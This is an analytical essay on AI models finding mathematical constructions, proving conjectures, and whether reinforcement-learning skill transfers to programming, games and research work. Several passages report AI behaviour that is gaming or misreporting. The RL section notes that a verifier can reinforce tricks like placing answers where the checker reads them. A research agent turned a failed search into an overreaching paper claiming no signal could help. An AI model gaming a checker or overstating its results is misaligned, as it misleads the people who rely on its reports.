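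Training aimed at constructions could also change the correlation, even with no search programs in the comparison. In the example with five language models, suppose the developer of the weakest model trains it on constructions until it scores 6 on them, while its general score stays at 1. The results become (6, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and the correlation falls from 1 to 0. Anyone who relied on past data to predict the new model's general ability from its construction score would have overestimated it.

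If all five developers did the same and each model gained five points on constructions, the results would be (6, 1), (7, 2), (8, 3), (9, 4) and (10, 5). The correlation would still be 1, even though the gains had nothing to do with general ability. A high correlation across models can therefore occur even when training on constructions has no wider benefit. Only training experiments can show whether it has one.

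Developers will likely have more incentive to train in this way as constructions attract attention, because a new mathematical record is good publicity. Once developers compete for such records, a correlation measured earlier may no longer hold.

### Matching ranks and different levels of skill

Even a perfect and lasting correlation would show only how the models rank against each other. As in the first section's example, the model that is best at constructions in a group can still be poor at everything else.

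There is also no natural scale for comparing the two levels. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, that doesn't make the first 50% better at mathematics. Zhang counts strings, for example, so Opus 5.5's answer with 12 rows scores three times as much as the answer with 11. If he had counted rows, the two answers would have scored 1.33 and 1.22, and most of Opus 5.5's overall lead would have disappeared.

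The choice of reference affects a score as much as the choice of scale does. In a separate experiment with cap sets in twelve dimensions, Astra found 12,544 points without tools, which is 97% of the best construction Zhang used as a reference but only 25% of the proven upper limit of 50,571. Nobody knows where the true maximum lies between the reference and the upper limit, so we can't tell how close Astra came to it.

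A model's performance can also vary greatly within one family of constructions. When Zhang asked Astra for networks with at most four links per point, its networks had 53% as many points as the published record for paths of up to five steps, 98% for six and 15% for seven. Its network for seven steps had only three more points than its network for five, while the record rises from 364 points to 1,320. These are single attempts, so part of the variation may be chance. But if the result at six steps is a poor guide to the same model's result at seven, it is a much poorer guide to the model's performance in another kind of work.

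## From finding objects to proving theorems and building theories

Finding constructions is only one part of mathematics, so the closest test of wider ability is whether models can do other kinds of mathematics. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that the vast majority offer no checkable object to search for. If models that excel at constructions could not prove general statements, their skill would be narrow even within mathematics.

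### What the format leaves out

Two conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number patterns, show the difference. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used both to test language models.

In 2014, Thomas Ordowski conjectured that a certain total is a multiple of the whole number n only when n is 1 or a prime. The total is found by taking, for each number from 1 to n, the largest number that divides both it and n, adding up the results, and then adding 1. For n = 5 the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 10, which is a multiple of 5. For n = 6 it is 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 6 + 1 = 16, which isn't a multiple of 6. Claude found a counterexample, 23,492,890,653,051, which equals 3 × 37 × 43 × 42,307 × 116,341. When n is a product of different primes, the sum before the final 1 is the product of 2p − 1 for each of those primes p. Here that gives 5 × 73 × 85 × 84,613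 × 232,681, and adding 1 makes 26n.

A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The smaller divisors of 6 are 1, 2 and 3, and adding one or more of them can give any total from 1 to 6. In 2011, Michael Engling conjectured that every even perfect number n gives exactly n different totals in this way. Checking examples could not prove this, because nobody knows whether there are infinitely many even perfect numbers. Claude proved it by using the known form of these numbers to show that the totals include every whole number from 1 to n. For 28, the smaller divisors are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 14. The first three give every total up to 7, including 7 extends the range to 14, and including 14 extends it to 28.

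A construction benchmark could ask for a counterexample to either conjecture, but only Ordowski's has one. The Riemann hypothesis has the same asymmetry, as described earlier. Epoch AI left it out of FrontierMath: Open Problems because mathematicians expect no counterexample exists. Epoch AI did include a problem that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which concerns the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. Mathematicians have no settled view on whether that conjecture is true.

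The benchmark also leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Tests of proof-writing share much of this bias, so the need for a checkable object can't be the only reason for it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, most of which call for proofs. More than half of the statements are in number theory or combinatorics, and only 180 are in algebraic geometry.

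In his commentary for Epoch AI, Thomas Bloom warns that "there may be something about the kind of constructions asked for" that makes them especially suitable for AI. Daniel Litt suggests one possible reason in his interview with Epoch AI. Someone looking for a counterexample to an inequality can naturally start by writing code, which models are good at. A program probably wouldn't help with a conjecture about the more abstract objects of algebraic geometry.

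### Proofs and disproofs in OEIS Open

Adamczewski's benchmark tests whether models can also prove or disprove open conjectures. A Google DeepMind team had collected 2,649 of these from the OEIS, used its Gemini model to choose 500, and used an AI agent to write them in Lean. Technical problems ruled out eight, leaving 492. A model can solve a problem by submitting a formal proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

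DeepMind's own system for these conjectures, AlphaProof Nexus, works like AlphaEvolve. It keeps a population of unfinished proofs, has a language model revise them, and can pass difficult steps to AlphaProof, a program specialised in searching for Lean proofs. Adamczewski instead gave general-purpose models a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported their remaining budget:

| System | Conjectures attempted | Limit per conjecture | Resolved |
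|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | Up to about $50 spent on the hardest solved | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Random 100 | $200 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Random 100 | $200 | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Random 100 | $200 | 44% |

Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures and AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44, both at an average cost of about $10 per solution. This is evidence that the models don't need specialised search to prove things. It is less clear evidence that general-purpose systems are better, because AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out about three months before Opus 4.8. Adamczewski also gave models 476,000 mathematics papers or a more elaborate agent, but neither improved their results on the random 100.

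He shows the split between proofs and disproofs mainly in charts. On the random 100, roughly half of the solutions were proofs. He lists the 100 most expensive of the 153 solutions that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 found between them, and 76 of those are proofs. If about half of all 153 were proofs, most of the 53 cheaper solutions must have been disproofs.

Of the 24 disproofs on the list, 21 rest on a specific counterexample, such as Claude's 14-digit number, and so closely resemble verifiable constructions. Most of the 76 proofs are different because they establish a pattern for every prime or every whole number, although a few depend mainly on checking a finite range by computer. Models that can find counterexamples can therefore also prove general statements, at least about number sequences.

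Nobody knows how many of the 492 conjectures are true, so the even split doesn't show equal skill at proving and disproving. Suppose Opus 4.8's 147 solutions were half proofs and half disproofs. If half of the conjectures are true, it resolved about 30% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If 80% are true, it resolved only about 19% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. People usually record a conjecture after checking many cases, so most of them may well be true, which would mean the model was much better at finding counterexamples.

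The conjectures are also easier than the term "open problem" suggests. Adamczewski thinks most have received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47%, the OEIS entry on the underlying sequence lists no references or links. Engling's conjecture, which Claude proved for $3, probably remained open for years because hardly anyone had tried to prove it.

Some Lean statements don't express what the mathematician meant. One conjecture concerns the largest number of regions that n overlapping pentagrams can divide the plane into. The Lean version replaced the drawings with plain numbers and built the conjectured maximum into the definition, so Claude proved it without any geometry. *Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 such mistakes in its collection. These mistakes make absolute scores less reliable, though Adamczewski doubts that they strongly favour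 one language model over another.

### Harder theorems

FrontierMath Erdős is a much harder test, and GPT-6 Astra solved only two of its 68 problems within the budget. Astra is also the best model in Zhang's tests at constructions without tools, but the two benchmarks share only one other model, Claude Fable 5.1, so this is weak evidence about whether the two skills are correlated.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. These further experiments brought the total cost to more than $220,000, and 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems all failed. The five solutions are a mixture:

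| Problem | Verdict | What the solution establishes | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | Some sets of numbers with distinct subset sums are denser than Erdős thought possible | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | Every network close enough to being two-colourable needs at most three colours | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | The sums of pairs from any n whole numbers involve many different primes | 4 of 4 |
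| 548 | Proved | Every network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | For every fraction from 1 up to 2, some graph has that fraction as its growth exponent | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, is the closest to a construction. The aim is to find a set of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum and the largest member is as small as possible. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have different sums for every selection, but the second set has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that the largest member can fall below any chosen fraction of 2ⁿ.

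The solution to Problem 74 is formally a disproof too, but it required a theorem about every network of a certain kind. A network is two-colourable if you can colour its points with two colours so that no link joins points of the same colour. A triangle, for example, isn't two-colourable. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite network could need infinitely many colours even if every group of n points became two-colourable after deleting a limited number of links, however strict the limit. Astra disproved this by finding a limit for which three colours always suffice.

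Its argument deletes a few links at a time to remove longer and longer odd loops, until two colours are enough. It then restores the links in reverse order and uses the third colour to repair any clashes. Epoch AI correctly calls the result a counterexample, because the limit refutes a claim about all limits. But almost all of the work went into proving that no network could break the three-colour rule. Problem 571 is the reverse case, since its verdict is "proved" but its statement is that certain graphs exist. In content, three of the five solutions (74, 126 and 548) are mainly theorems about all objects of some kind.

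People outside Epoch have since solved more of the problems. As of 29 October 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed solutions to 17 of the 68, many of them from an OpenAI release earlier that month. This suggests that the number of hard theorems AI could prove was growing quickly, but 17 out of 68 isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because it combines everyone's attempts and has no limit on spending.

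The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged there could be errors in results without formal proofs. Most results lacked one; Hindustan Times counted machine-checkable code for 127 of at least 372 problems. The release also includes a claimed proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture in algebraic geometry, a field in which Litt judged models weak in January. If experts confirm it, it would be better evidence of breadth than another result in combinatorics. Because OpenAI selected the results, they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

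First Proof, a project that has mathematicians judge written proofs, tests something closer to everyday research. Its contributors supply problems from their own work that they have solved but never published, so each problem has a short proof that no model can have seen. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing their source. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, seven problems received at least one passing grade, though no single system necessarily solved all seven. A pass from one referee is weaker evidence than a formal proof, but the referees also considered novelty and exposition, which Lean doesn't check.

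QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 corrected problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. These problems have known answers, and a model can give the correct answer without proving it. In results also published in September, Astra scored 3% on the Erdős problems. This shows how much harder it is to produce a new theorem with a formal proof, though the Erdős problems are also harder in themselves. Litt had already said in early 2026 that saturating FrontierMath wouldn't be relevant to whether models could search for new mathematical phenomena.

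### Have AI breakthroughs mostly been counterexamples?

Dan Romik predicted in mid-2026, in the same commentary as Bloom, that AI would prove at least one dramatic new result within a year. He also expected that, for at least that long, breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and lean heavily towards counterexamples and "rare" mathematical objects.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits this well, and so do some of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Astra constructed a non-sofic group, a group that finite systems of permutations cannot approximate. Whether such a group existed had been an open question since mathematicians introduced the idea in 1999. Astra also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, under which certain groups are determined by an algebra built from them. It found infinitely many different groups with the same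 algebra.

Others among the ten results could not be established by finding an example. Astra proved Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives, in every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. OpenAI lists new upper limits on sphere packings and error-correcting codes. Romik seems to have been right about length, since the manuscripts for all ten results total 249 pages, or about 25 each.

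The most dramatic claim is again a counterexample. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, always have smooth solutions. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the negative answers the official problem allows. OpenAI's Lean proof uses a statement already in the collection, with only minor changes in presentation, so OpenAI could not have made the problem easier by rewording it. If the result holds up, Romik's prediction of a dramatic result has come true. Litt predicted in early 2026 that AI would not solve any of the seven problems on its own within ten years, and he may already be wrong.

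Romik's prediction therefore fits the most famous results better than it fits the whole record. The record is also selective. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says the company tried other major problems without success. If most of those failures called for proofs, the ten successes would make the model look more balanced between finding objects and proving theorems than it is.

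Even if models strongly tended to find counterexamples, that would not show that they are poor at proofs. Mathematicians may have spent their effort trying to prove a false conjecture, as with the unit distance problem, and left the counterexample for a newcomer to find.

### Theory building

Every benchmark in this section starts from a question that someone else has already stated. Mathematicians also decide which questions to ask and invent the concepts that make them answerable. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the crucial lemmas should say than to prove them. (A lemma is an intermediate result used to prove a larger one.)

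Litt told Epoch AI that he would be persuaded AI could do this kind of work if it produced an interesting new definition, a new technique, a theory, or a question or conjecture that revealed a new phenomenon. In early 2026 he thought none of these had appeared, though it had surprised him that models had learned to apply well-known techniques reliably.

Several of the major results came later, but mathematicians have been slow to credit AI with anything on Litt's list. In his mid-2026 commentary, Bloom still described AI's progress as using existing ideas. In their September paper, he and Adamczewski call the solutions of three Erdős problems, including the unit distance problem, a "watershed moment" for meaningful AI research. They don't claim that Astra's five solutions contain new techniques, and they write that mathematicians have yet to digest these proofs properly.

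Problem 1 is an example of that digestion. Astra's proof uses a sequence of matrices with particular properties. While trying to understand it, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found this version more natural.

But the boundary between solving problems and building theories isn't sharp. To write a long Lean proof, a model has to state lemmas that nobody gave it, and the shrinking sequence of networks in problem 74 is an idea of this sort. Litt sees a continuum between applying an old technique and inventing a new one, which might amount to "taking 100 different things and putting them together". He thinks time is part of what's needed, since he usually has to spend months on a problem before he solves it, but he isn't sure it's the only thing.

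He also gives a reason to think that construction skill could contribute to theory. In his account, ordinary mathematicians work through many examples and notice patterns, which others then turn into definitions. He says that even the grand theories of famous mathematicians rest on this patient work. Some important objects, such as the sporadic groups, first appeared as isolated curiosities. A machine that easily finds strange new examples could therefore speed up theory building even if it never proposed a definition.

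That is a strong argument that such machines are useful, but it doesn't show that they can build theories. When FunSearch found its record cap sets, people noticed the symmetries and used them to narrow the search. People also turned AlphaEvolve's results on an inequality about polynomials into conjectures.

Litt doubted in early 2026 that models could take the next step. Mathematicians learn about a new object by playing with it and working out special cases, which he calls making friends with it. He thought a model could read a paper about Gestalten, a new kind of space that the mathematician Peter Scholze is developing, but couldn't gain that familiarity without further training. He also expected that a model asked to look repeatedly for interesting examples in algebraic geometry would fail essentially every time. The results since May are a reason to test this again, because models have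 become much better at sustained work.

Such a test would be hard to automate. A verifier can confirm that a definition is consistent and that a theorem follows from it, but not that the definition is worth having. Mathematicians usually learn whether a definition is worth having when other people start using it, and a lemma that appears in only one proof has not yet been shown to be useful in this way.

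## Whether the skill carries over to work outside mathematics

Models that find mathematical constructions can often prove theorems too, but that doesn't show whether the skill makes them better at programming, research or paid work. Comparing different models can't settle this question, so researchers train a single model on one kind of task and measure how its scores on other kinds change.

### How a model learns from a verifier

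Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the passing ones more likely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models this way on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 512 problems.
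2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO, the usual method, divides these differences by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 answers fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. No person has to read the roughly 1.6 million answers the model writes over 200 steps.

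The program checks only the final answer, so training reinforces whatever helped to produce it. That could be a generally useful habit, such as going through cases one by one. It could also be a trick that works only in algebra, or the habit of putting the answer where the program reads it.

### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Another copy learned by imitation, from a larger model's written solutions to the same problems. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

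| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
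| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised every one of these scores, including programming by 11 points, which is evidence of transfer. Imitation produced nearly the same gain in competition mathematics but damaged several other skills, so two models with similar mathematics scores differed widely in other skills.

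The size of the transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues summarise it by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. Relative gains give a lot of weight to tests with low starting scores, and planning accounts for about 87% of the total relative gain on the four tests of other reasoning. The planning score rose about sixfold under both kinds of training. A jump that large may mean that the untrained model could often solve the problem but failed to give the answer in the expected form.

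The result also depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics data. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

They explain this with a simplified account in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that before training, a model would use strategies A, B and C on a new problem 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and that the right strategy always succeeds. Training on similar problems then rewards A and B equally and never rewards C. In this account, training eventually eliminates C and leaves A and B in the same ratio as before, at 62.5% and 37.5%. The chance of success therefore rises from 30% to 37.5% if the new problem needs B, but falls from 20% to zero if it needs C.

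A search for a construction needs only one success, even among a thousand failures, so it is a concern if training reduces the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was that training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the untrained Qwen model rarely solved, mathematics training raised both measures. Single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

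Other experiments found losses too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that Llama and Gemma models improved at skills they had been weak in but got visibly worse at some they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost much less. According to *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), open reasoning models became worse at perception and at staying faithful to their sources. The paper proposes mixing other tasks into the training. This preserved those abilities in two models that handle both images and text, but it means the models are no longer trained only on mathematics.

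### Is it the mathematics that helps?

A gain in programming after mathematics training doesn't show that mathematics was the cause. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Where and What to Reward?* with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained one copy on 5,000 mathematics problems with a verifier. They trained another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests without checking its answers against correct ones, using rewards from a neural network that predicts which responses people prefer.

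| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training and chat training each raised the programming score by 24 points. Both copies even gained about the same amount on MATH500. Yin and colleagues attribute most of that gain to better reasoning, because formatting errors were rare before and after training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar result from training the same base model on four subjects. The model's MATH500 score rose by about 20 points whichever subject researchers used, though mathematics gave the best final result and puzzles gave the smallest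 gain. But skill at logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the training included them.

The most likely explanation is that these models had already learned a good deal of mathematics and programming from their original training text, and almost any reasonable reinforcement learning got them to use it. *When Domains Interact* suggests this for mathematics. If so, many other kinds of training would also have produced much of the improvement that looks like transfer from mathematics. That improvement should also run out once a model has learned to use its existing knowledge.

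Some evidence comes from a stronger model. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations about mathematics in which a teacher comments on its attempts. The trained model beat the baselines on 7 of 10 unrelated tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, with an average improvement of 5%. However, the model practised using feedback, which is a broader skill than mathematics and more plausibly carries over to other work.

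### Training on counterexamples

All of the mathematics problems in those experiments have known answers. The nearest thing to a test with constructions is in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, by Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026). They removed one condition from each of a set of undergraduate theorems and kept 4,707 cases in which the result was false and a program could check a counterexample. For instance, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval always has a maximum. Without the word "closed" this is false, and a counterexample is f(x) = x on the interval between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints.

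They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, first to imitate good counterexamples and then by reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The all-or-nothing reward gives a point only for an example that makes the conclusion false. The partial-credit reward also gives something for satisfying the conditions that remain. The scores are in per cent, and the imitation score for finding counterexamples comes from a single run:

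| Test | Before training | After imitation | Partial credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a valid counterexample | 30 | 35 | 49 | 46 |
| Solves school word problems (GSM8K) | 83 | 82 | 88 | 88 |
| Recognises a true theorem as true | 27 | 0 | 33 | 66 |

Training a model to find counterexamples raised its score on school word problems by about five points. Its score on MATH-500 rose much more, from 13% to 65%, but Zouak and colleagues say part of that gain came from the model learning to present its answers properly. The word problems are better evidence because the model already presented those answers properly.

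The last row matters more for judging a model by its constructions. After imitation, the model never recognised a true theorem when it received the same kind of prompt as in training. It had seen only false claims, so it produced a "counterexample" to everything. The two versions trained by reinforcement learning are almost equally good at finding counterexamples, so someone who saw only those could not tell the models apart, yet one recognises true theorems twice as often as the other. The researchers attribute this difference to how each reward scores submitting nothing. With partial credit, a bad example scores higher than no example, so the model keeps guessing. With the all-or-nothing reward, both score zero, and the model learns to submit nothing when it is unsure.

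Zouak and colleagues tested nothing outside mathematics. None of these experiments therefore shows whether training on constructions improves a model's other work.

### Training on games

A network trained by AlphaZero's method to play chess can do nothing else. Researchers have since trained language models on games and found that some of the skill carries over to other tasks.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play three simple games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses, a poker game with a three-card deck, and a negotiation over resources. As *Stratagem* (2026), a later method built on SPIRAL, explains, such games need no human graders, because each player wins, loses or draws. The models saw no mathematics problems during this training. Liu and colleagues then gave them eight tests, six of mathematics and two of broader knowledge and reasoning:

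| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

This effect depended on the opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. Training against a fixed opponent, another language model, raised the win rate against it from zero to 62.5% but gave smaller gains in reasoning, apparently because the model was learning that opponent's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues also looked for particular habits in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, the models went through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems call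 for it.

The poker game alone raised the smallest Qwen model's average to 43.4, nearly as much as all three games together. A game with three cards can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed. Training on the game seems to have made it reason more carefully with that knowledge. This fits the small gain for the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason before it played any games.

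Later studies had similar results. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains models on the results of a game search that ranks the possible moves. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised the win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 45% and the average on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. A larger Qwen model that already reasoned at length had little room to improve in mathematics. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks. It then scored 63.48% on new problems from Reasoning Gym, a computer-generated collection, and beat versions trained on mathematics and on code. However, Reasoning Gym includes many puzzles and games, which may have given the game-trained model an advantage.

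These results weaken the argument from chess. AlphaZero's network started from random settings and had no other abilities to improve, whereas a language model starts with broad general knowledge, so training it on a narrow task need not make it a narrow system. But the models that gained most were small and had little previous training in reasoning. A leading model's developer has probably already trained it to reason carefully, so more practice on games or constructions is unlikely to help it as much.

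### What strong mathematical models do elsewhere

Experiments on small models can't show how far the abilities of the largest ones extend. For that, one has to give them other work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two AI papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and a further budget for computing. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

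The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

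The other agent was supposed to design a way to detect when data had changed in character. After several ideas failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A verifier for constructions would not have accepted a failed search as an answer, but nothing here stopped the agent from writing one up.

Opus 4.8 also resolved 30% of the open conjectures in OEIS Open. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also done well on those conjectures. That model made many of the same mistakes as Opus 4.8 and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Both models settled open mathematical questions but could not write an acceptable research paper.

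The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the standards differ. Most of the conjectures had received little attention, while the papers had to be good enough for a leading conference. There were also only two research questions, and a system that succeeded 30% of the time would fail both about half the time. The low grades are stronger evidence than the number of failures, since neither paper was close to acceptance. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the new ones knowing that an AI had written them, which may have affected the grades. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Both companies have since released stronger models.

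The Remote Labor Index tests paid work more directly. It uses real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, most of which call for images, video or other media. Human graders compare the AI's work with the work the customer accepted and judge whether the AI's version would have satisfied the customer. On Epoch AI's podcast in early 2026, Greg Burnham said that AI systems were not close to meeting that standard. He described a test case in which a model was asked for the Superman logo and produced an unrecognisable blob. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models at the time, had solved the open hypergraph problem, but Burnham didn't say which model had drawn the logo. His description is also too old to compare with GPT-6 Astra's construction scores.

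Results on ARC-AGI-3 have changed faster. The test consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in its 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, even though the model could solve an open mathematical problem. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

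Astra was also the best model in Zhang's tests of constructions without tools, so the same model led on both skills. But the gap between its two scores shows how much a result can depend on the scaffold. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found an even larger effect in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it received the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7% when it received pictures, and 0.3% with the game's original text description. A low score outside mathematics may therefore partly reflect how the task is presented to the model. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a paragraph of text is usually enough to state a problem completely.

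### Weak transfer or missing feedback

One explanation for this unevenness is that mathematical skill doesn't carry over well. Another is that the other tasks are harder for reasons unrelated to the subject, because they take longer and give no clear sign of progress. The tasks can be sorted by those two features:

| | Clear way to check the result | No clear way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Constructions such as the hypergraph problem: some solved | Self-contained office tasks in GDPval: close to the maximum score |
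| Long | Rebuilding a program in MirrorCode: solved up to a considerable size | Research papers: both rejected |

MirrorCode is a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The AI gets a program's documentation and can run the program any number of times, but it can't see the code, and it has to write a new program that behaves identically. By early 2026, AI systems had done this for a program of about 16,000 lines, but not yet for the largest programs, which have around 100,000. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, guesses that the 16,000-line program would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, but he calls this extremely speculative.

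So neither length nor the lack of an exact check necessarily makes a task too hard for AI models. They seem to struggle when a task is long and also lacks an exact check. This favours the second explanation and fits Daniel Litt's view that mathematics and other work share the same obstacles.

Two findings fit less well with the idea that a lack of feedback explains weaker performance outside mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents reviews by other AI systems, which identified many of the flaws that human experts later found. Over fifteen rounds, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment by researchers at Epoch AI in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had all solved open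 mathematical problems, played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes, but did not improve. A board game gives a clear result every time, so a lack of feedback can't explain why the models failed to learn from experience in this unfamiliar setting.

The missing feedback may matter more in training than during the task. Developers can reward a model for millions of correct mathematical answers, but they have no program that can identify a good research decision. Yin and colleagues' results for conversation fit this, since the model trained with a verifier did far worse than the one whose rewards reflected people's preferences. But this version of the explanation depends on transfer being weak, because if practice in mathematics produced good judgement in general, a model would not need separate training to get it.

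Current evidence suggests that training on mathematics improves some other skills, but only to a limited extent. It helps with programming and short reasoning problems, though other kinds of training help about as much. There is little sign that it helps with deciding what to try next over several days of work, which requires research taste.

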